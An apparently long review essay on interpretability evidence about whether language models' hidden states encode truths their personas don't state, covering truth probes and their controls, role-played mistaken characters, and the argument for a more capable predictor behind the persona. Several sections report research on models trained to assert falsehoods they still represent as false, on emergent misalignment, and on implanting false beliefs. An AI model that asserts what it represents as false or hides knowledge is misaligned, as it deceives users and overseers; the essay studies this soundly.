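Features of the question can also account for much of a probe's accuracy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictors that use only the prompt, including the category of question. The probes predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better overall and 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects, but both differences were within the noise.

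*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a predictor that already used the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, it raised the AUC by at most 0.004. Probes did better on the identifier task when used alone, but the identifier by itself was enough for an AUC of 0.983, so a probe's performance alone is a poor guide to how much it adds.

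This objection is stronger for some kinds of answers than for others. The wrong spouse's name doesn't look like a fragment, and when Gekhman and colleagues trained classifiers on words alone, the classifiers scored about 50%. But the objection does apply to probes of longer answers if nobody has compared those probes with a text-only classifier.

### Realistic falsehoods

Azaria and Mitchell made their false statements by swapping in random values, so many were absurd. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* tested the same type of classifier on harder falsehoods. For each fact, it kept only false versions whose probability under the language model was nearly as high as the true version's, or higher. It also dropped facts the model seemed not to know. The best classifier for Llama 2 7B averaged 77% accuracy across topics, compared with 83% on the original statements.

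That is a moderate drop, and in one way the 77% is better evidence than the original 83%. The probability of the sentence could hardly separate these true and false statements, so the hidden states must have contained something that this probability lacked. (The study didn't test whether the model could label the new statements correctly when asked.)

Accuracy fell sharply on statements that the models had written themselves. The researchers asked each model every trivia question ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. With the standard cut-off, new classifiers trained and tested on these answers averaged at most 59% accuracy for Llama 2 7B and 58% for OPT-6.7B, where chance is about 50%.

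These are the errors that matter most to users, but the test is unusually hard because it leaves out questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The classifiers also used the hidden state at the last token, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the signal strongest at the words that give the answer. So the result doesn't refute their higher scores, but it does show that a classifier that works on textbook sentences may not work on a model's own mistakes.

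### Consistent features that aren't knowledge

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a direction without labels, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth also satisfy this condition.

The proof works for any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe can give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 if the feature is present, and the reverse if it is absent. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the consistency term of the loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is also zero, and this useless probe has the lowest possible loss.

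A linear probe can't represent every such feature, so the proof doesn't establish what the method finds in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. They applied CCS and two other label-free methods to the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and all three did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The other two methods detected the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes detected it perfectly.

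The researchers then replaced the random word with a statement of whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The label-free probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Such a probe could be detecting what some speaker in the text would say, which a researcher looking for the predictor's own knowledge wants to rule out. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

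According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) also found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

Labels remove most of this problem. Ordinary probes trained on correct answers worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including the ones with Alice. But labels record what the researchers believe. If researchers share a mistake with most of the training text, we can't tell whether a probe trained on their labels tracks the truth or what people generally say. The objection is therefore weak for questions with settled answers, such as who a person married, but strong when a model might know things its developers don't.

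### Recall and truth

Suppose a model has often seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together. It may correctly write that Obama worked in Chicago and wrongly write that he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same recall process produces both sentences, and that hidden states mainly reflect this process, not whether its result is true.

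The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences, each about a fact from a public database. To see whether a wrong answer depended on the model's associations with the subject, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the answer begins. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated, like the error about Obama's birthplace. They called all other errors unassociated, such as a guess of "Portland" for the birthplace of someone the model has no information about.

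The table gives AUCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Monthly Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row is the most damaging because page views, which have nothing to do with the network's internal activity, detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. A probe with a high overall score may be distinguishing famous subjects from obscure ones. Since only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, an average over all errors would mostly hide the probe's weakness on them.

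Part of the difficulty is there by definition, because Cheang and colleagues counted errors as associated when they resembled correct answers on an internal measure. Even so, the probe had an AUC of 0.69 on Llama's associated errors, where the probability of the answer was no better than chance. That score is too low for the probe to be a dependable detector, but it suggests that the hidden states contain a little information about the errors the model makes with confidence.

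The objection applies less directly to Gekhman and colleagues, who compare several answers to the same question, so the subject's fame can't affect how those answers are ranked. The ranking could still depend on how strongly the model associates each answer with the subject, which would favour "Chicago" over the less familiar correct answer.

### Another model's hidden states

If a probe detects something particular to one model, another model's hidden states should be less useful for the same prediction. *Masked by Consensus* tested this with probes that predict whether a model will answer a factual or mathematical question correctly, using hidden states from the end of the question, before any answer. Over all the questions, the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were no better than another model's for predicting their own success. Gemma 2 9B's hidden states had a small advantage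 on factual questions, about 0.02 in AUC.

Both models in a pair were right, or both were wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions. This agreement can hide private information, so the informative questions are those that only one model answered correctly.

There, a model's own states had the advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The roughly 5% advantage in the paper's summary means that they closed about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUC. The gain in AUC itself was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. The published percentages imply that the models' own probes reached AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so even the better probe was close to guessing. A model's own states had no advantage in mathematics.

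The test also slightly favours a model's own states. On the chosen questions, the other model succeeded whenever the target failed, so any information in the other model's states about its own success would mislead predictions about the target. We would expect a small positive difference if models have some private information about which facts they can recall, but this bias could also produce part of it. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, showed significant gains of 0.022 and 0.015 on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third, so the advantage didn't grow with model size.

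This evidence is about predicting success from a question, and it doesn't directly test whether a model's hidden states rank proposed answers better than another model's would.

### Which output the probe has to beat

How much a probe seems to reveal depends heavily on which of the model's outputs it is compared with. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden states contain more information about right answers than models' outputs use.

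One experiment used 50 questions with known answers to find the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It then scored each candidate answer to a new question by how far the answer's hidden state lay in the direction of this difference. Scoring answers this way raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 48% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 28.7% to 80.4% on TruthfulQA.

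The lower figures came from a method often called cloze scoring. For each candidate answer, the researchers computed the average log-probability of its tokens after the question, without showing the model the other options. This penalises a right answer with unusual wording. Kadavath and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA suggest that a model can also do much better when it sees the options labelled with letters.

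The study didn't compare the direction with lettered answers. The same models might have expressed more of their knowledge in that format, so the direction's large gains over cloze scoring don't establish that the models had knowledge they couldn't express.

The gains on TruthfulQA also depended on which dataset was used to find the direction. In the three smallest models, a direction found on ARC-Challenge raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 percentage points, while one found on TruthfulQA's own questions raised it by 38 to 45 points.

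One possible reason is that TruthfulQA's candidate answers contain strong cues, since TurnTrout's decision tree reached 79.6% without using the questions. The directions that Armstrong and colleagues fitted to 50 TruthfulQA questions scored between 72% and 81%, so they may rely on some of the same cues. The ARC-Challenge direction also didn't help with answers a model had written itself. Using it to choose among five generated answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever there was one.

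### What remains of the 40% gap

Gekhman and colleagues report as their main result that a probe was 40% better, in relative terms, than the best output score at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The same calculation on Villuri and colleagues' results gives much smaller gaps.

| Task | Model | Relative gap between the probe and the best output score |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Qwen3-0.6B | 9% |
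| Logic | Qwen3-8B | 1% |
| Short maze paths | Qwen3-0.6B | 20% |
| Obscure facts | Gemma 2 9B | 57% |
| Obscure facts | Mistral 7B | 48% |
| Obscure facts | Llama 3 8B | 14% |
| Obscure facts | Qwen3-32B | 12.5% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the figures for facts compare answers to the same question, while the others compare items across the whole test. Also, even a perfect probe would have produced a gap of only 2% for logic at 8B.

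A misplaced threshold cannot explain the 40% gap, because Gekhman and colleagues' measure depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a threshold does not change. Their output scores also included P(True), which ranks answers in almost the same order as a margin between "True" and "False" would. A margin could still do slightly better where P(True) is so close to 1 that several answers tie, because the study counts ties as failures.

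The contrast more likely comes from the difference in task. In the logic items, everything the model needs is in the prompt, and the larger models nearly always work out the verdict. Facts about an obscure marriage or record label have to come from memory. *Masked by Consensus* also found its small trace of private information in this kind of recall, where associations can be mistaken for truth.

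The evidence that model size affects the gap is weaker. On logic, the gap was smaller at 8B parameters than at 0.6B. On facts, the only result for a model above 9B parameters, Qwen3-32B, was at the low end of the range. But Llama 3 8B had a gap nearly as small, so differences between model families could explain the result on facts.

The 40% gap therefore holds as an average over three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on facts that they rarely recall. The controls make it less clear how much of the gap reflects knowledge of the right answer and how much reflects sensitivity to familiar pairings or to the form of an answer. A useful test would be to train the same probe on a different model's hidden states for the same candidate answers. If that probe ranked the answers equally well, the gap would mostly reflect what makes right answers recognisable to language models in general, rather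 than knowledge that one model holds but does not output.

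## What a model represents as true while it plays a mistaken character

When an assistant gets a question wrong, the network behind it may be wrong too. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by having the model play a character whose mistakes they already know. If a model says that the Sun orbits the Earth when it plays Aristotle, but otherwise says that the Earth orbits the Sun, the mistake comes from the role. Researchers can then check which of the two claims the model's hidden states represent as true during the role-play.

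### Alice, Bob and three hypotheses

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) considered three ways a network might store what its characters believe. Their experiment had a reliable character, Alice, and an unreliable one, Bob.

| Hypothesis | What a probe could read while Bob speaks |
|---|---|
| Each character's knowledge is present only when that character is | Bob's answer only |
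| Every character's knowledge is readable in every context | Alice's answer and Bob's |
| One central representation, adjusted to fit the character | The truth, or a typical speaker's view, with Bob's error added on top |

Researchers fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to give the right answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero.

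The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts the right answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Bob's prompts reveal which it learned. The measure is

share recovered = (AUC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.89. The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and scored against the truth, which averaged 0.53. While the model was giving Bob's answers, the best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference, an AUC of about 0.85. It recovered 75% when the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest.

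This is unsurprising for addition, because Bob's rule requires the true sum. But Bob can place a city by its longitude without working out its hemisphere, and the probe still recovered 91% on that task, about the same as for addition (92%).

These results count against the hypothesis that only the current speaker's knowledge is present, but they don't clearly distinguish between the other two. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to follow the model's output when tested on Alice's prompts, which suggests that Bob's answers can be read while Alice speaks. However, Bob's rules often use simple features of the question, such as longitude, which a network might represent no matter who is speaking.

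The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Training also required every model to use the truth, since it had to answer correctly for Alice. A model trained only to answer as Bob might not preserve the truth as well.

### False examples and late layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar pattern with prompts that named no character. They gave models up to 40 solved classification examples with consistently wrong labels, as though the writer always confused the categories. They then applied the output layer to the hidden states partway through the network. Unlike a probe, this method needs no training on labels.

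In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, right and wrong examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. The table gives averages over 14 datasets.

| Base model | Wrong examples, full network | Wrong examples, late layers removed | Right examples, full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% |
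| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% |

Removing GPT-J's late layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points it had lost because of the wrong examples. The middle layers were still wrong more than half the time, so we can't conclude that they hold the right answer and the late layers discard it. The gain was small in the other two models.

Halawi and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some attention heads in the later layers attend to the labels of similar examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by 38.9% on average and barely affected accuracy with correct examples. The researchers chose the heads using a single toy task, in which vegetables might be labelled "sport", so the heads appear to copy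 labels in general. The later layers therefore add at least some of the error, and researchers can remove it, as the hypothesis of a central representation predicts.

### Fifteen historical characters

Unlike Bob, who is only a name attached to a rule, the characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) have whole outlooks. They are ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The researchers tested two chat models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B.

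For each character, they wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the character would have believed. For Darwin, one such statement is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also wrote 120 false statements, on similar topics, that the character would have rejected. If training made a model more accepting of falsehoods in general, it would affect both sets.

Sturgeon and colleagues induced the characters in several ways. The simplest was to prompt the model with a description of the person. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. In a deeper method, Open Character Training, they started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then trained the model on the character's reflections about itself.

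For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. These models were trained on bad medical advice, and the Llama model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions.

The characters took hold. Asked for their name, birthplace and similar details, the Llama models answered in character 100% of the time with a prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. The researchers then measured three things:

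- **Probe shift.** A linear probe scores each statement on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. The shift is how far training moves a set of false statements up this scale.
- **Defence under challenge.** The researchers put a false claim in the assistant's turn, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judges whether the assistant stands by the claim.
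- **Use in reasoning.** The user asks a further question whose answer depends on the claim, and the judge decides whether the reply is consistent with it.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe shift | Defended | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

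The order of the probe shifts was the same for Qwen3 8B, at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

After ordinary fine-tuning, a model can answer as Darwin in almost every reply while its hidden states still represent the aether's existence almost as they did before. The challenge test supports this, since the same fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, but only 14.2% of the false ones. If they were only being faithful to the character, they should have defended both about equally. They often withdrew the false claim while still speaking in character.

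The role had some effect, since the models defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected. The probe and the challenge test also agreed somewhat about individual statements. Models defended about 7% of statements with a probe score one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

### Playing a belief and holding it

These tests give a working distinction between playing a belief and holding one. A model plays a belief when its character asserts a claim, but the network still represents the claim as false, gives it up when challenged and doesn't reason from it. A model holds a belief to the extent that the claim functions like the other things the model has learned. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements and don't claim that models literally have beliefs.

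By this standard, a model with ordinary character fine-tuning is playing the character, and one with the deeper training is doing something in between. Besides defending the character's errors, the Llama models with the deeper training denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The table makes the deeper training's effect on the hidden states look more certain than it is. The 0.12 is the shift in falsehoods the character believed minus the shift in those the character rejected, measured at layer 30. But the researchers found that around that layer, a truth probe trained on plain text performs at chance on chat-formatted text. At layer 56, where the probe works well, the figure is 0.20, compared with −0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning.

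Those figures come from probes retrained on each fine-tuned model. With the original model's probe, the figure for the deeper training at layer 56 is only 0.04, but it rises to 0.39 when the researchers reset the scale to the trained model's own true and false statements. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

The figures for emergent misalignment aren't directly comparable with the others either. The 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, not for a character's outdated science. Ordinary factual falsehoods moved by only 0.01. The 56% covers 13 categories of falsehood, including harmless ones, and according to the appendix, the behavioural tests partly measure a general unwillingness to back down. That unwillingness can't fully explain the result, because the misaligned Llama model defended only 35% of the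 true statements it had made.

The shift itself is fairly robust. Using the original model's probe made it larger, at about 0.5. A longer course of training doesn't explain it either. When the researchers trained an Ada Lovelace character with the same recipe and the same number of examples (7,049, all written in her character), the shift was 0.17, against 0.44 for misalignment, and the model defended 3% of its falsehoods, against 46%. (The 0.44 is well above the 0.28 in the main results, which shows how much these numbers vary between measurements.)

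Here too, a truth probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. These once-respectable errors therefore scored well above ordinary falsehoods even before fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues did rule out that the probe simply tracks what a character would believe, because the direction that separates what a character would believe from what it would reject is almost at right angles to the truth direction.

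A model playing a mistaken character is like an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the character's lines, but some other training also changes what the author thinks. The gap between what the network represents as true and what its persona says then narrows because the representation has become less accurate, and a probe can't recover what training has overwritten.

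Other work disputes what emergent misalignment changes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it brittle, with only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change in character rather than corrupted knowledge. Sturgeon and colleagues found only a tiny shift on ordinary facts, which fits that description, but the shift they found on atrocity claims suggests the change isn't confined to behaviour.

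### Asserting what the network still represents as false

Training can also teach a model to assert a falsehood without making the network represent it as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then wrote wrong answers to new questions in these subjects, but when it was given answer options, its token probabilities still favoured the right ones. The more obviously wrong the training answers were, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When the training data was about mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% with mildly wrong data to over 60% with the most wrong.

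In a second experiment they taught the model false versions of 12 recent news facts, one at a time, with two framings. One set of answers came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from instructions that described a world in which it was true. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the answers. They then used a truth probe to measure how much of the original fact had survived:

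surviving belief = (average score of true version − average score of false version) / spread of scores on unrelated text

With the instructed answers, the more the model still believed the true fact, the more misaligned it became. The correlation across the facts was 0.96, although one fact about Pluto did not fit the trend. The coherent story replaced the true fact more thoroughly and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This agrees with *Believe It or Not* (2025), which found that consistent documents and direct repetition matter more than realism for implanting a belief. Sturgeon and colleagues took their challenge and reasoning tests from that paper.

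This doesn't necessarily contradict Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that misaligned models represent some falsehoods as truer, because the two groups scored different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact they had taught the model, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims about atrocities that weren't in the medical training data. A network might keep representing what it was taught as false, learn from it to play a dishonest speaker, and change its representation of other claims as a result. Nobody has tested that whole chain. The evidence from the 12 facts is also correlational, and the two framings differed in wording as well as in how deeply they changed the network.

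Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make Qwen3-8B believe a false fact, rather than just play along with it, by putting the fact in a special tag in the prompt. When they decoded the middle layers of the original model into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than without the fact. The model mostly treated the fact as something stated in the prompt, and in simple questions about such facts, it used the fact as its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

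They then trained the model on documents about ten thousand false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag. With new facts, the rate rose to 86%, and the internal signs of falsehood disappeared. Yet the model backed down under repeated challenge more often than models trained on one particular fact. Holding a belief is therefore a matter of degree, and no single test is enough to establish it, since this model held the belief by the internal measure but only weakly by the behavioural one.

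### When the truth reading follows the role

The strongest evidence against the model keeping a stable representation of what is true behind the character comes from long conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell right yes-or-no answers from wrong ones. To stop the probe from just detecting what the model would say, they included prompts in which it was "opposite day" and the model was supposed to reverse its answers.

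They then replayed a script in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For general science questions, the probe still scored the right answers as more factual, but for questions about chakras, it scored the wrong answers as more factual. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to zero on chakras.

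In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the reading switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken a position. Smaller versions of Gemma changed less, and the smallest hardly changed at all.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not as a change in what the model knows. The rapid switching supports their interpretation, since a lasting change in knowledge would not reverse with every turn. But their result also means that a probe may detect what the character believes instead of what the model knows. On the topic under discussion, the probe's readings fit the hypothesis that the model has separate knowledge for each character, whereas Mallen and colleagues could still read the truth when the model was playing Bob.

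One possible explanation is that the probe detects what a reliable speaker would say in the current context. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed that networks group speakers with shared features into personas and use these personas to distinguish true statements from false ones. A long conversation might change which claims the network associates with a reliable speaker, while a name such as "Bob" does not.

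Lampinen and colleagues also used a different method, reading the hidden states at the assistant's own answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues mainly scored statements in the user's turn. Sturgeon and colleagues found little difference when they scored statements in the assistant's turn, so position alone probably doesn't explain the different results. A more direct test would score Darwin's false beliefs at the end of a long conversation in which the model has defended them as Darwin.

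### Whether token probabilities reveal the author

To play a character, a predictor has to give different probabilities to different speakers' words. Those probabilities should therefore help to identify which character wrote a text. Let q(x) be the probability that the network gives to text x under a particular prompt. The evidence that a pirate character wrote x, rather than the assistant, is the log-likelihood ratio

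log q_pirate(x) − log q_assistant(x)

Suppose the pirate prompt makes each token 1.65 times as probable, on average, as the assistant prompt does. A 20-token sentence is then about 22,000 times as probable under the pirate prompt, so even one sentence can be strong evidence.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) studied whether a model's characters can use such information when asked. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries, either as one of those characters or as the ordinary assistant, and said whether it had written them.

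The assistant gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. G. compared these claims with a difference in entropy, which here means the network's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads:

entropy gap = entropy when reading as the assistant − entropy when reading as the character that wrote the text

The larger the gap, the less often the assistant claimed the text, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters.

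When the reader judging a text was a distinctive character such as the pirate, comparing the reader's entropy with the true author's predicted the reader's claims poorly. Comparing it with the assistant's entropy worked better. G. tried 23 characters as the standard of comparison, and the assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive readers. This suggests that the assistant remains a reference point even while the network plays another character. But the resulting rule worked only moderately well for a reader left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.47 between predicted and actual claims.

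G. speculates that the network runs a likelihood-ratio test with the assistant as the default alternative. Low entropy alone can't explain the model's claims of authorship, because it assigned high probability to famous passages and still denied writing them. It also claimed summaries by its base model, so "Me" may mean "something I could have written". Changing the hidden states along a direction linked to entropy moved the probability of "Me" from about 0.05 to 0.99, which shows that such information can affect the answer. But the change worked mainly on the tokens before the summary, so it doesn't establish that the network compares likelihoods for the text it is judging.

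The experiment covers one model and concerns style, not truth. A model writing as a pirate can summarise a news article accurately, and token probabilities that identify the pirate don't indicate whether the summary is right.

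## The argument from the gap to a more capable hidden predictor

A network that can write as a librarian, a pirate or a mistaken astronomer can do more than any one of those characters. Some people go further and infer from the gap between a model's probabilities and its persona's words that a far more capable predictor lies behind the persona, perhaps one more capable than any human. The inference needs four premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

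| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| 1. The model's probabilities or hidden states hold information that the persona does not report. | How well each reading separates right answers from wrong ones |
| 2. The information belongs to the predictor, and neither the probe nor the experimenter supplied it. | Controls that use another model's hidden states or the text alone, and interventions on the hidden states |
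| 3. The information amounts to a capability that could be used. | How much outside help it takes to turn the information into right answers |
| 4. The capability exceeds the character's, and perhaps any human's. | Direct comparisons with people, and questions that nobody can answer yet |

### Calibration can improve without any gain in knowledge

Much of the evidence people cite for the first premise concerns calibration, which is a poor guide to knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, one forecaster knows only that average and says 30% every day. Another studies the sky. She is certain of rain on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them. She is certain of dry weather on the other 60, and it rains on 6 of them.

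The Brier score, the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + variance of the outcomes

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group of days. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The variance depends only on the weather and is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

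| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% on 40 days, 0% on 60 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 60% on the same 40 days, 10% on the other 60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The forecaster who knows nothing about any particular day scores better, although only the other forecaster's predictions help people decide when to carry an umbrella. Relabelling her forecasts, as in the last row, removes the miscalibration but leaves the resolution unchanged.

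The rise in GPT-4's calibration error after post-training isn't evidence that its base model knew more. To support the first premise, a probe or token score has to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the persona does. Several do, but the persona sometimes does better, as when GPT-4's stated percentages described survey answers better than its token probabilities did.

When the persona makes an error, the underlying network sometimes has no better answer. Marks and colleagues think that when chat models miscount the letter R in "strawberry", the underlying network probably lacks the correct count too.

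A fact can also go unreported without a persona that conceals it. In another example from Marks and colleagues, a developer trains a network to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network can already play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets the same denial either way, but in the second case no character has lied.

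### Whose information it is

A novelist may know from the first chapter who committed the murder, while her detective works it out only in the last. She then has information of her own that the character lacks. But she may not have decided yet. A reader could test this by stopping her at chapter ten and having her write the ending five times. If every ending names the butler, she probably had him in mind, but if the endings name four different people, she was improvising. Similarly, the network that played twenty questions had no object fixed in advance, since regenerating its last reply sometimes produced a different one.

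*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a strong reason to expect that a language model is sometimes like the novelist who has decided. It compares the training text to the view from a camera. Events happen, people write about some of them, a program collects some of the writing, and the network is trained only on the result. Representing the events that the camera was pointed at helps the network predict what the camera will show next.

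Hubinger and colleagues consider the idea that a network simulates one writer at a time and nothing else. They find it implausible for capable models, because what people write depends on their surroundings. For example, to predict the next message well in a thread where two neighbours argue about a broken lift, a model needs some representation of the lift, of what the other neighbour said, and perhaps of the landlord. They expect an imperfect simulation of the world, with more detail close to the writer and less further away, because each extra detail improves the predictions by less.

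This makes the second premise plausible in general, and it fits the experiments in which researchers could still read the truth while a model played a mistaken character. It doesn't validate any particular probe. For the 40% gap on obscure facts, for instance, no one has yet tested whether a second model's hidden states would rank the same answers equally well.

Some rough accounting helps to separate what the network contributes from what the experimenter does. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, then picking that answer out of everything the model might say takes about

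log₂(1/p) bits

of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At a probability of one half that is a single bit, and at one in a thousand it is about ten. Gekhman and colleagues' probe chose the right answer more often once the researchers had added it to the candidates by hand. The network did recognise the added answers, if the probe was responding to correctness at all. But the researchers had already done the part that the network found hard, at a cost of around ten bits for each question.

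### From information to a capability

Suppose a clerk stamps YES on every application but records an accurate grade for each one in a private ledger. His stamps suggest that he can't tell good applications from bad ones. Anyone who finds the ledger can choose a pass mark and correct every stamp, including those on future applications. The clerk therefore needs a few bits of help only once to become a competent grader, whereas a model that needs ten bits of help to produce an obscure name needs another ten for each further name. It seems fair to say that the clerk has a hidden capability and the model has, at most, hidden information.

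The small Qwen model that accepted every conclusion resembled the clerk, since one fitted cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Marks and colleagues found a stranger case when they asked a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model checked and confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, but began its reply by saying the sum was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. They attribute the initial answer to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic.

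A developer can try to reach hidden abilities without a probe by conditioning the predictor, or giving it a context in which the desired text is the likely continuation. For example, Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing it a researcher starting a project and asking for the outcome a year later. The network then has to predict the year in between.

In the camera analogy, a prompt can only specify what the camera would show, which limits the method. If a thief took a diamond from a vault and put a picture of it in front of the camera, a predictor of the camera would forecast the same image as if the diamond were safe. Likewise, we can write in a prompt that three experts have checked the following proof, but that doesn't make the proof correct. The network will predict the kind of text that follows such a statement, and some people who write such statements are wrong.

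Most developers rely on post-training instead, and researchers disagree about how much of a chat model's ability it creates. On one view, post-training only draws out what the base model could already do. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with programming. A base model was trained on both good and bad code, and it often writes bad code because bad code is often the more likely continuation. Training it to write good code then mostly means selecting an ability it already has.

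If that account is complete, the third premise is strongly supported, because every ability of today's chat models was once a hidden capability of a base model. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a position close to this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he writes that the various methods for building AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

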